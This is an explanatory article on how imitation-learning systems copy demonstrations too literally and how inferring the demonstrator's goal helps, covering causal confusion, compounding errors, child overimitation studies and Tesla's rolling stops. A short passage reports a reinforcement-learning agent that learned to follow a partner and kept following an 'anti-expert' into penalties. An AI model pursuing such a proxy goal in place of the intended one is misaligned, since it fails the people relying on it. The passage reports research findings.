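# Over-literal imitation: how learning systems copy demonstrations too closely, and what inferring the goal does about it

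## Copying an action and understanding its purpose

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns a task from recorded examples of people doing it. Each example, called a demonstration, is a sequence of situations paired with the actions that a person (the demonstrator) took in them. Engineers use these methods for tasks that are easier to show than to describe, such as steering a car or handling objects with a robot arm. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) compares this approach with reinforcement learning, in which an expert scores the system's own attempts. In imitation learning, the expert does the task, and the system learns from the difference between the expert's performance and its own. Language models also learn by imitation. Their training text was largely written by people, and *Behavior Cloning is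 Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a body of expert demonstrations.

A recording of a demonstration shows what the person did but usually not why. A system trained on it may therefore copy over-literally, which means reproducing features of the demonstration that did not serve its purpose, or that stop serving it when circumstances change. The best-known remedy is to estimate what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and then work out how to achieve it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell named the problem of inferring goals from behaviour "inverse reinforcement learning" (IRL) in 1998, though control engineers had studied essentially the same problem since the 1960s as "inverse optimal control".

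### Four ways to copy too closely

A learner can come to rely on an incidental cue, which accompanies the right action in the recordings but isn't the reason for it. Researchers call this causal confusion. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on teaching robot arms, gives the example of a person showing a robot how to serve coffee. If a bowl always stands to the left of the cup, the robot may learn to go to a position beside the bowl. It then succeeds in every scene that resembles the demonstrations, but fails when someone puts the bowl elsewhere.

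People make mistakes when they demonstrate a task, and those mistakes go into the data with everything else. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), the task is to hit a puck. A robot that mimics a clumsy teacher learns to hit it only occasionally, as the teacher did, though this is plainly not what the teacher meant to show. When people habitually break a rule, the violations also enter the data, and nothing in the recording marks them as behavior to leave out.

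A robot may also repeat a demonstrated motion after the situation has changed, such as reaching for where a cup used to be. *The Imitator Game* (2026) is a benchmark for this problem. A robot watches a video of a person doing a task, then must do the same task in its own scene with the objects available there. The two scenes become less alike over four levels, until replaying the person's movements no longer works. Every model tested succeeded less than 13% of the time on tasks outside its training. This figure doesn't separate failures to understand the task from failures to carry it out, such as dropping the object. Models that had already trained on the benchmark's dataset improved greatly after ten paired demonstrations of a new task, each pair consisting of one by a human and one by a robot.

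The remaining form of over-literal copying is to treat whatever the demonstrations never showed as unimportant. Good drivers seldom leave the road, so recordings of their driving contain very little about what lies beyond the kerb. A learner that concludes this area doesn't matter will have no reason to avoid it. This problem is harder than a misleading bowl or a missed puck because the information is absent from the data, so interpreting the data better can't recover it.

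### What a copier and a reward learner each compute

Both kinds of learner end up with a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, but they learn it in different ways. Researchers write the policy as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, fits the policy directly to the recorded actions. It looks for the policy π that minimises

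> Σ −log π(a | s), summed over every pair (s, a) in the demonstrations.

The term −log π(a | s) penalises the policy for giving the recorded action a low probability. The penalty is about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 at 0.01. Minimising the sum is the same as maximising the probability of the whole set of recorded actions. When actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, engineers often minimise the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions instead.

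No part of this sum refers to what the actions achieved. *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots that move among pedestrians, states the assumption that the task's objectives are implicit in the demonstrated behaviour, and the hope that a robot which acts like the expert will get similar results. It often will. If the demonstrations are clean and the learner can represent the expert's policy, the statistical distance between the copier's runs and the expert's shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, however long the task is. When the expert errs, Sriraman and colleagues point out, plain cloning guarantees closeness only to the erring expert. More data then produces a more exact copy of the mistakes. They also prove that, once slips become more frequent than about one per run, correcting for them afterwards can need a number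 of recordings that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if the learner knows how often the expert slips and in what way.

A reward learner fits something else. A reward function is a numerical score for situations or actions that stands for what the demonstrator wants, and reward inference is the attempt to estimate it from behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), gave the version that is easiest to follow by hand. The learner starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function R before any evidence, and revises it in the light of the demonstrations D:

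> P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × ∏ [ exp(β Q_R(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_R(s, a′)) ]

The product runs over the recorded pairs (s, a), and the sum in the denominator runs over all the actions a′ available to the demonstrator in situation s. Q_R(s, a) is the total reward, under R, that the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on. Dividing by the sum turns the scores into probabilities. The bracket therefore models a noisily rational demonstrator, who usually picks the better action, sometimes a worse one, and rarely a much worse one. The number β sets how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, so the demonstrations carry no information about R. At a large β the demonstrator almost never chooses badly.

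Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) produces a probability distribution over reward functions. Other kinds of IRL settle on a single reward function, for example by matching how often the demonstrator meets each feature of the environment. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping the distribution, because several reward functions generally explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations. However, earlier Bayesian methods worked only on small problems, while single-answer IRL was already used in Google Maps and in cars on busy roads. The method Bajgar and colleagues propose is the first Bayesian one to learn from raw pixels.

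### A corridor with a spill

An invented example shows the difference between the two computations. A robot learns to carry mail through a building from recordings of a clerk. At a fork, the clerk can take a short route of 4 steps or a long one of 6, and somebody has spilled water on the short one. The robot considers two reward functions, both of which subtract 1 for each step. Under hypothesis A, walking through the spill subtracts a further 5, and under hypothesis B it subtracts nothing more. The return, or total reward for a trip, is then as follows.

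| Route | Spill on the floor, hypothesis A | Spill on the floor, hypothesis B | Dry floor, either hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −9 | −4 | −4 |
| Long | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The clerk takes the long route. Only the choice at the fork counts as evidence, since after it there is just one way forward. Suppose the clerk is noisily rational, with β = 1. Under hypothesis A, in which the clerk dislikes water, the probability of taking the long route is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁹), about 0.95. If the clerk does not mind water, it is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴), about 0.12. If the two hypotheses started out equally probable, the probability of A is now 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.12), or about 0.89. A second trip by the long route would raise it to 0.98. These results depend heavily on β. If the clerk is so erratic that β is 0.1, the first trip raises the probability of A only to 0.56.

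Then someone mops the floor dry. Every recording shows the long turn at the fork, so the policy with the lowest cloning penalty always makes that turn, and the copier walks 6 steps where 4 would do. A policy that works from camera images could in principle learn to make the long turn only when it sees water, but without a recording of a trip on a dry floor, its training doesn't favor doing so. The reward learner recomputes its route. On a dry floor, the short route returns −4 and the long one −6 under both hypotheses, so it takes the short one without having to determine which hypothesis is true. Ramachandran and Amir called the reward function the most transferable description of a task because the learner can compute a new policy from the same reward when the environment changes.

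The two methods also treat the clerk's mistakes differently. Suppose the spill stays, and on one of ten recorded trips the clerk absent-mindedly walks through it. The policy with the lowest cloning penalty gives the short route a probability of exactly one in ten, so a robot that draws its actions from that policy walks through the water as often as the clerk did. A robot that always takes the policy's most probable action would avoid this mistake, but it would still copy any mistake that most of the recordings share. For the reward learner, the nine detours far outweigh the one lapse, so hypothesis A is almost certain and the robot goes around the water every time.

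Incidental cues are harder to handle. If a yellow warning sign stands beside every spill in the recordings, a reward function that penalises signs fits the clerk's behaviour as well as one that penalises water, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the prior. Inferring a reward does not remove this ambiguity, but it keeps both explanations under consideration so that a designer or a further demonstration can distinguish them.

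If the clerk instead makes every recorded trip on a dry floor, before the spill, the recordings show only the short route, which is sensible when the floor is dry. When there is a spill later, the copier walks straight through it because it learned to take the short route. The recordings don't help the reward learner either. Both hypotheses predict the same behaviour on a dry floor, so their probabilities are still 50:50, and the reward learner can only average over them. The short route returns −9 or −4 with equal probability, for an expected return of −6.5, while the long route returns a certain −6, so the robot takes the long route. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for the mean reward function is also the one that loses least on average over the remaining uncertainty, which justifies this averaging.

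The robot avoids the water only because of its prior, and by a margin of half a step. If p is the prior probability of hypothesis A, the short route is worth −4 − 5p, and the robot takes the detour only when p is above 0.4. With p set at 0.3, it would walk through the spill just as the copier does. For anything the demonstrations never showed, protection has to come from another source, such as the prior, a question to the clerk or a new recording. Bajgar and colleagues' method can choose the starting point of the next demonstration to reduce the uncertainty as much as possible.

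Inferring the goal can also go wrong in the mopped-floor example. Both hypotheses explain the clerk's detour only in terms of the number of steps and the water. Suppose the clerk was actually avoiding the short route so as not to disturb people in a meeting room there, and the spill was a coincidence. Neither hypothesis includes this reason, so once the floor is dry, the reward learner takes the short route past the meeting with full confidence. The copier has no information about the meeting either, but it disturbs nobody because it keeps taking the long route.

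### Children, chimpanzees and puzzle boxes

Psychologists who study the same choice in living learners distinguish imitation, in which an observer copies the form of an action, from emulation, in which the observer pursues the result by any means that work. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, built a puzzle box to tell the two apart. A person opened a bolt on top of the box and pushed a stick into the hole beneath, where it hit a barrier and did nothing. The person then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. The box came in two otherwise identical versions, an opaque one that hid the barrier and a transparent one that showed it.

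Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and sixteen children aged three and four, from two Scottish nurseries, saw the whole sequence three times before their first turn. The researchers then measured the share of each subject's stick insertions that went into the useless top hole. Among the chimpanzees that began with the opaque box, the median share was 59% with that box and 6% with the transparent one. Among the children who used the boxes in the same order, the median was 71% with the opaque box and 80% with the transparent one. Seeing the barrier made no measurable difference to the children, although the experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary and had left the room.

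The groups were small, six chimpanzees and eight children for each order of boxes, but the contrast has held up. Psychologists now use "overimitation" to mean copying actions that the observer can see are unnecessary. This definition excludes the children's behaviour with the opaque box, because they could not tell which actions were unnecessary. Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, in *‘Over-imitation’*, reviewed 54 studies of it. Adults also overimitate, including outside the laboratory. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, put a transparent box among the games at Edinburgh Zoo and had a researcher, dressed as an ordinary visitor, open it using unnecessary steps while real visitors watched. Of 100 people who saw this and then got the reward out themselves, 84 copied some or all of the unnecessary actions. Of 121 who had not seen anyone use the box, 18 did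 anything similar.

Still, overimitation varies more than these numbers suggest. Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, used a transparent box to test Aka hunter-gatherers and their farming neighbours, the Ngandu, in the Congo Basin. Among those who retrieved the reward, 60% of Aka children emulated, compared with 15% of Ngandu children, 11% of Aka adults, and none of the Western children of similar age. Overimitation may not be unique to humans. Mackie and Huber (2024), in *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*, describe pet dogs that copy their owners' pointless actions. A 2023 review, *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, found that evidence of overimitation in apes was still lacking. It is uncertain how far any of these rates apply to everyday life. Marin,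 Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, note that many scoring schemes give the same mark to a child who taps once and a child who taps five times, and that a prize or a friendly chat beforehand may change what children do.

One account of why children copy steps that visibly do nothing is that they take any deliberate action by an adult to be causally necessary. A 2007 experiment by Lyons and colleagues, which Hoehl and colleagues discuss, partly supports this. Five-year-olds who were alone in the room and had been told to do nothing "silly and extra" still copied useless actions on a second container when a bridge joined it to the one with the reward. When the researchers broke that connection, the children mostly stopped. But mistaken beliefs about the mechanism cannot fully explain the copying. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton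 (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, used familiar objects that left little to misunderstand, and 62% of the children overimitated at least once. Children who copied an unnecessary action later rated it sillier than children who had skipped it did.

Hoehl and colleagues conclude that children pursue two kinds of goal, learning how a thing works and fitting in with other people, and that which one dominates depends on the setting. Using the top hole doesn't help a child get the sticker, but a child who thinks the point is to do the task the way it is done here has also inferred a goal and acted on it efficiently. Judging that somebody copied too much therefore always requires an assumption about what the demonstration was for.

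Copying every step makes sense with the opaque box even without a social motive. Suppose the reward is worth 10 and the effort of pushing the stick subtracts 0.1. If p is the probability that the push matters, skipping it saves 0.1 and loses 10p on average, so it is worth including any step with more than a 1% chance of being necessary. An adult deliberately performing the step three times is good evidence that the chance is higher than that. Many devices have hidden workings, so copying every deliberate action is a useful rule of thumb that usually wastes a little effort but occasionally saves the whole task. With a transparent box, an observer can see the stick stop at a barrier and put p near zero. The chimpanzees' behaviour was consistent with this calculation, as they copied the useless step when they could not see inside and dropped it when they could. Those that began with the transparent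 box mostly continued to omit the step when given the opaque one, with a median of 8% of their insertions in the top hole.

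## The driving network that brakes because the brake light is on

In the corridor example, the spill could not be separated from the warning sign beside it using the recordings alone. Driving data contain a similar cue, but the driver's own actions produce it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever someone presses the brake. Two identical networks learn by behaviour cloning from recordings from this car. One receives images showing the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

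Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second, and the driver brakes for ten seconds, or 100 frames, to let a pedestrian cross. The brake light lags by one frame, so it is still off in the first frame of braking and still on in the first frame after the driver lets go. A network that brakes exactly when the light is on differs from the driver in 2 frames. Responding to the pedestrian is harder, and a network that does so but starts and stops braking half a second late differs in 10 frames. Behaviour cloning scores agreement frame by frame, so it favours the first network, as would a test on recordings not used in training.

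On the road, the light is off when a pedestrian steps out, so the first network doesn't brake and the light stays off. In the recordings, a competent driver's braking turned the light on, but now only the network's own braking does. A network with both inputs could do best by following the light and also braking for new pedestrians, but in training, braking for new pedestrians improves only one frame per stop.

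De Haan and colleagues used the car as an illustration and tested the idea in simulation, on three Atari games and two standard control problems: driving an underpowered car up a hill and making a one-legged robot hop. For each task, they trained one policy on the ordinary input and another on input that also included the previous action, which in the games was a small number printed on the screen. All the policies predicted unseen expert actions almost perfectly, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the number had a lower prediction error than the other policy but also scored lower.

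They also cite Wang and colleagues' 2019 results from driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One network saw the car's own past positions and the other did not.

| Input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied widely, but all three driving measures favour the network that predicted less accurately.

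De Haan and colleagues propose testing which inputs the expert was responding to. An input with n components gives 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train one network to work with any of these sets by switching off a random selection of components at each training step and giving the network a list of which ones are on. They can't tell from the demonstrations which set is right, so they then gather new evidence in one of two ways. The first is to run the policy with different sets, record the total score of each run, and estimate how much each component contributes to the score. The second is to find the situations where the policy's actions differ most from set to set, and ask an expert what to do in them.

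Running the policy worked better than asking the expert, which helped in the hill and hopping tasks but not in the Atari games. In those two tasks, after tens of runs, scores approached those of a policy without the misleading input. In Pong, running the policy led the method to keep the ball and paddles and discard the printed number. Both versions work best when each component of the input carries a single factor. Mixing the hill task's three inputs together lowered the score after expert questions from −140 to −165.

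The version that runs the policy also needs a score, which is information about the goal that the demonstrations don't contain. Using this version on a real road would mean letting a car drive for a while on the hypothesis that brake lights cause braking.

### Cars that stay stopped and policies that repeat themselves

A car's speed can mislead a network in the same way as the dashboard light. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained networks in the simulator CARLA to drive using a camera image, a navigation command and the car's current speed. The demonstrator was a program that knew the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian and drove well, so the recordings contained little bad driving to copy. But a stationary car in those recordings, such as one at a red light, almost always stayed stationary in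 the next frame, so the networks learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. They stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem.

The researchers counted an inertia failure whenever a car stood still for at least eight seconds before the time limit with no attempt to use the throttle. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data. Although the researchers had 100 hours of driving, most of their best results came from using only 10.

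The network still needs the speed as an input, because a single image doesn't show how fast the car is going, but it was also trained to predict the speed from the image. This encourages it to pick up visual cues to the right speed, such as free road ahead or the state of a traffic light. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still got stuck, and *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) was still dealing with the same problem four years later.

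A network that sees several past frames can often work out the previous action from them, and repeating that action is usually an excellent prediction. At a red light, a policy that always repeats the previous action is right at every step except the one where the driver sets off, so on the road it would never set off. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They measured it on six simulated robots by training a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. On all six, the cloned policies' actions were easier to predict than the experts', with an error 8 times lower on the one-legged Hopper and 38 times lower on the Humanoid. Some cloned cheetahs never started to move, and a walking robot fell over because its right knee stayed extended.

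Past frames are still useful. When Wen and colleagues hid the robots' velocities, cloning from two frames beat cloning from one on five of the six robots. So they tried to remove only the harmful part of the history. A second network learns to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, while the policy learns features that prevent this. The second network also receives the current action, so the policy can keep any information the two actions share.

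On Hopper, this training made the policy about ten times worse at predicting the expert's actions on unseen recordings, but raised the reward from 293 to 683. Adding a limit on how much information the features could carry raised it to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. On Humanoid, the full method raised the reward only from 565 to 671, while the expert scored 4,963. Wen and colleagues add that the improvement was not yet significant for policies that work from images.

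### How small errors accumulate

A policy's actions partly determine what it sees next, so an early mistake can lead to others. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed how bad this can get. Suppose a cloned policy errs with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations that the expert visited, and the task has T steps. In the worst case, the first error takes it somewhere that no demonstration covers, and it errs at every step from then on. A first error at step t then costs T − t + 1 steps, so

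> expected number of wrong steps ≤ ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε T(T + 1) / 2.

Like Ross and Bagnell's own bound, εT², this grows with the square of the task's length. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, the formula allows an average of about 50 wrong steps per run. If the policy could recover after every error, the average would be 0.1. Ross and Bagnell also showed that an environment with only three situations can produce the quadratic growth.

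In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published DAgger (dataset aggregation), a method that teaches the learner to recover from mistakes. The learner first trains on ordinary demonstrations and then attempts the task. An expert labels each situation it reached with the right action. The learner adds these labels to its data, retrains and tries again. The bound becomes uTε, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u is as large as T and the bound is again quadratic in T.

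DAgger can also correct the brake-light network. On its first attempt, the network drives towards a pedestrian with the light off, and the expert answers "brake" for every such frame. The new data therefore contain many frames in which the light is off but the car should brake. However, de Haan and colleagues found that on the hopping robot, DAgger needed tens of thousands of expert answers to match the reward that their own method reached with a small number. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, add that people find it hard to state the right control at each moment when their answers don't move the car.

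For years, theory seemed to show that a learner's error grows with T² when it copies recordings but only with T when it can question an expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much of this gap came from how earlier analyses measured error. Those analyses used the average share of steps on which the learner and the expert disagreed. Foster and colleagues used the logarithmic penalty, −log π(a | s). Its sum over a run reflects the probability of the whole recorded sequence, so making it small limits the chance that a run departs from the expert's at any point, including the first error from which the others follow.

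Foster and colleagues prove that, with n demonstrations, N candidate policies and a total reward between 0 and R, the learner's shortfall is at most of the order of R log N / n. This bound doesn't depend directly on the number of steps, T. If each step can earn up to one point, then R = T and the bound grows in proportion to T, as with DAgger when mistakes are recoverable. The proof assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, that the learner can represent the expert's policy, and that the learner uses one policy for all steps. Under these conditions, DAgger has no general advantage. If the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth can be unavoidable. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned policies' shortfall did not grow with longer runs.

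This result doesn't make the brake-light network safe. Following the light gives the wrong action at the start of every stop, so enough recorded stops would rule it out. But N is enormous for a large neural network, so the bound may require far more recordings than anyone has.

### The wrong cause or an unfamiliar situation?

Spencer and colleagues argue that "causal confusion" is a misleading name. In causal inference, confounding usually comes from a hidden variable that influences both the supposed cause and the effect. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the policy's input included every relevant variable, even the previous action. With unlimited recordings of every situation, plain cloning would learn the right response to each one, such as braking when a pedestrian steps out while the brake light is off.

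On this view, the failure is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. Some error remains because the data are limited or the network can't represent the expert's policy. This error does the most damage when the policy relies on inputs that its own actions change, because each mistake then makes the next more likely.

De Haan and colleagues present causal confusion as an effect of distribution shift, so the two sides agree about much of the mechanism and disagree mainly about the remedy. A policy that relies on the wrong cause needs the right inputs, whereas one that fails because of feedback needs training for the situations its own actions create. Spencer and colleagues say that more data is enough when the learner can represent the expert's policy. They found that plain cloning did very well on the field's usual benchmarks, which they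 consider too easy. When the learner can't represent the policy, but the expert at least occasionally visits every situation the learner will reach, they say a simulator can correct for the shift using the existing demonstrations. They think the learner has to ask the expert for more only when it reaches situations the expert never visited.

The inertia problem got worse with more data, which seems to count against simply collecting more. But Codevilla and colleagues' demonstrator used the position of every vehicle, while the network had only one camera image. Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden common cause like this can make cloning fail even with unlimited data. They seem right about the brake-light example, where the pedestrian is in plain view. But human drivers also respond to things that a camera doesn't record, and in those cases it is hard to avoid describing the problem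 as causal.

### Remedies that add information

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly tackles the problem by giving the learner information that ordinary recordings lack. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses an eye tracker to record where the demonstrator looks. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian usually looks at the pedestrian, not at the dashboard. Software combines the gaze points from neighbouring frames into a map of where the demonstrator looked in the image. Training penalizes the network when the areas that activate it most differ from this map. The network doesn't need gaze data after training.

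Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games. When they printed the previous action on the screen, the cloned policy's score in Qbert fell from 8,646 to 3,597, and gaze training raised it to 5,840. Across the 15 games with the printed action, gaze training raised scores by an average of 27% over plain cloning. In CARLA, it improved the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. Gaze data doesn't show the network which past moment matters, though, and the researchers say their method isn't designed for the copycat problem.

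*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts de Haan and colleagues' search for causes to a modern robot policy. One simulated arm had to pick up a red cube and pass it to another. Six other cubes always lay in the same places during training, and the researchers removed them for the test. The standard policy's success rate fell from 89% to 23%, although the task had become no harder. The researchers' version, Causal-ACT, trains with random subsets of the image features switched off, then uses the task score to search for the best subset. It succeeded 96% of the time with the extra cubes and 82% without them.

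Much of this gain may come from the random switching itself, since a subset chosen at random already reached 48%. A simpler approach, training the standard policy on scenes with one to six extra cubes in varying colours and positions, did better still, at 91%. That requires new demonstrations and some idea of what will change, while Causal-ACT requires running the policy and scoring the results. Causal-ACT can also try only a tiny fraction of the possible subsets of the 153,600 image features.

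When something relevant is hidden, a learner needs to know how the situation works to choose which visible inputs to use. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot in a maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The wind also makes the goal easier or harder to reach. In the recordings, compass readings correlate with the expert's turns, but the correlation changes with the wind, and a learner that relies on it steers the robot into walls.

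The researchers start from a diagram of which variables influence which. A graphical test then selects the inputs the policy can safely use, and here it excludes the compass. Errors still accumulate on a long task, even with the right inputs. An earlier method that cloned the expert from the selected inputs reached 89% of the expert's performance in a medium maze, 71% in a large one and 31% with a humanoid robot on an even longer task.

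Tagor and colleagues therefore combine the selected inputs with inverse reinforcement learning. One of their two algorithms gives a reward of 1 to every step in the expert's recordings and 0 to every step the learner takes, and trains a policy to maximise its total reward over the task. This favours actions that lead back to situations the expert visited. The two algorithms averaged 90% of the expert's success rate, while methods that ignored the hidden causes scored close to zero. However, both algorithms need someone to supply a correct diagram.

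Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, rely on timing instead. Their example is airline prices, which reflect two things missing from the data: seasonal patterns that the staff know about and cost changes that they don't. If a cost change stops mattering after k steps, data from before those k steps is unrelated to today's cost change but still helps to predict today's situation. Their method looks for a policy whose average error is zero given only that older data, so recent cost changes can't distort what it learns. The method becomes weaker the longer a disturbance lasts, because older data is less help in predicting today's situation.

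An expert can also correct the policy while it works, as in DAgger. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, leave a large pretrained robot policy unchanged and train a small network to adjust its actions. When the robot goes wrong, a person takes over, and the small network learns the difference between the person's action, a_h, and the one the large policy would have taken, a_b. It seems natural to give the small network a_b as an input, but Guo and colleagues prove that this defeats the purpose. If the small network's correction is Δ, its error is

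> Δ − (a_h − a_b) = (a_b + Δ) − a_h.

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that clones the person directly. The small network receives a_b as an input and can cancel it exactly, so the two learning problems have the same solutions. The small network then has to learn the whole action from a handful of takeovers, without benefiting from the large policy's skill. Guo and colleagues call this causal confusion, although the theorem only proves that the task is equivalent to behaviour cloning.

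Their solution, like masking the dashboard, is to withhold a_b from the small network and show it only how large a movement the large policy intended. On a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large policy alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding the small network raised this to 95%, but including a_b among its inputs lowered the rate to 40%, with many attempts failing because the gripper hovered above the target until time ran out. On a real robot that plugged connectors into sockets, two hours of human corrections raised the success rate from 10% to 53%. DAgger-style retraining of the large policy on the same amount of correction reached 20%.

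### Following a partner into penalties

A system can also learn to copy without being trained on demonstrations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a reinforcement learning agent in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next, and it received rewards for the right order and penalties for the wrong one. During training, an expert partner in the same world visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

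The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it just as skilfully and was penalized repeatedly, even though it could observe the penalties. The reward function correctly described the task throughout. But as long as the partner was an expert, following it earned the same reward as working out the right order, so the rewards in training did not favor one over the other.

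## Cars trained on drivers who roll through stop signs

Even competent drivers routinely break certain traffic rules, and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) may have learned some of these violations from recordings of human driving. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes on motorways and city streets. Except in the company's robotaxis, a human driver must supervise it and remains responsible for obeying the law. Teslas were already rolling through stop signs before they learned to drive by imitation, so imitation does not explain the earliest cases.

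### A rolling stop written by hand

In October 2020, Tesla gave a group of owners testing FSD a function called "rolling stop". According to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the function let a car pass through an all-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every approach, at up to 5.6 mph. The driver had to enable it. It worked only if the car was already below that speed, the view was good, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise the car stopped completely.

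The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), met Tesla twice about the function in January 2022. Tesla then recalled 53,822 cars through a software update that switched the function off. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries related to the function.

Engineers chose to permit the rolling stop and wrote the conditions for it, so this recall is not evidence about imitation. A larger recall the following year is not evidence either. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) lists four situations in which 362,758 cars might infringe "local traffic laws or customs": driving through a yellow light that had been on for some time, pausing at a stop sign when the junction was clear, adjusting speed where the limit changes, and going straight on from a turn-only lane. NHTSA had raised the concerns, and Tesla recalled the cars although it disagreed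 with the agency's analysis. Impatient people do all four, but FSD at the time still chose its path largely by hand-written rules, so a violation that looks human may have nothing to do with copying humans.

### Version 12 and the drivers it learned from

Tesla was already working on a replacement for the rules. *Cars that learn from humans*, an excerpt from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, describes how the engineer Dhaval Shroff and his colleagues trained a neural network to choose the car's path by imitating what people had done in similar situations. By early 2023 they had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. The network worked poorly until it had trained on at least a million clips, and worked very well after about a million and a half.

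Shroff did not expect the system to drive like an average person, because the team used only clips in which the driver had handled the situation well. Human labellers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the clips. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

In August 2023, Musk live-streamed a drive using FSD version 12. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports him saying that the previous version had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code and the new one had basically none. No line told the car to stop at a stop sign. At one junction, the car slowed for the sign but crossed the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of people in the data Tesla had analysed stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators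 insisted.

These remarks are the most direct evidence that FSD learned a rule violation from its demonstrators. The evidence is still thin, consisting of one junction, one unreleased version and two executives' comments during a drive. The 0.5% figure also depends on what counts as a stop, since a car creeping at half a mile per hour looks stationary to most people. But the executives' account fits what behaviour cloning should do with such data. If the version shown already included the special training, that training had not fully worked.

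### What reweighting the examples does

Musk's remark leaves open how Tesla taught the network to stop. One standard way is to make some recordings count more than others, and a small calculation shows what this can achieve. Suppose 1,000 recordings show cars arriving at stop signs in similar conditions. If Elluswamy's figure holds, 5 stop fully and 995 roll through. Let p be the probability that the policy gives to a full stop, and count each full stop w times. The cloning penalty is then

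> −5w log p − 995 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 5w / (5w + 995).

With w = 1, the best p is 0.5%, so the policy reproduces the drivers' habit exactly. Counting each full stop 199 times raises p to 50%, and counting each one 19,701 times raises it to 99%. Deleting all the rolling stops, as a strict grader would, raises p to 100% but leaves only five recordings to learn from.

At such weights, everything else in those five recordings counts heavily too. If three of the five drivers stopped because a police car was nearby, the network may learn to stop for police cars, the same kind of causal confusion as braking for a dashboard light. If every full stop was for crossing traffic, the recordings of empty junctions contain no full stops, and no weight can make up for that. The developer then needs new demonstrations from drivers instructed to stop. Tesla employs drivers to produce training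 data. In *Article 39*, its request for an exemption from European rules, Tesla reports that trained operators have driven almost 2 million miles by hand in Europe to collect what it calls "golden" data.

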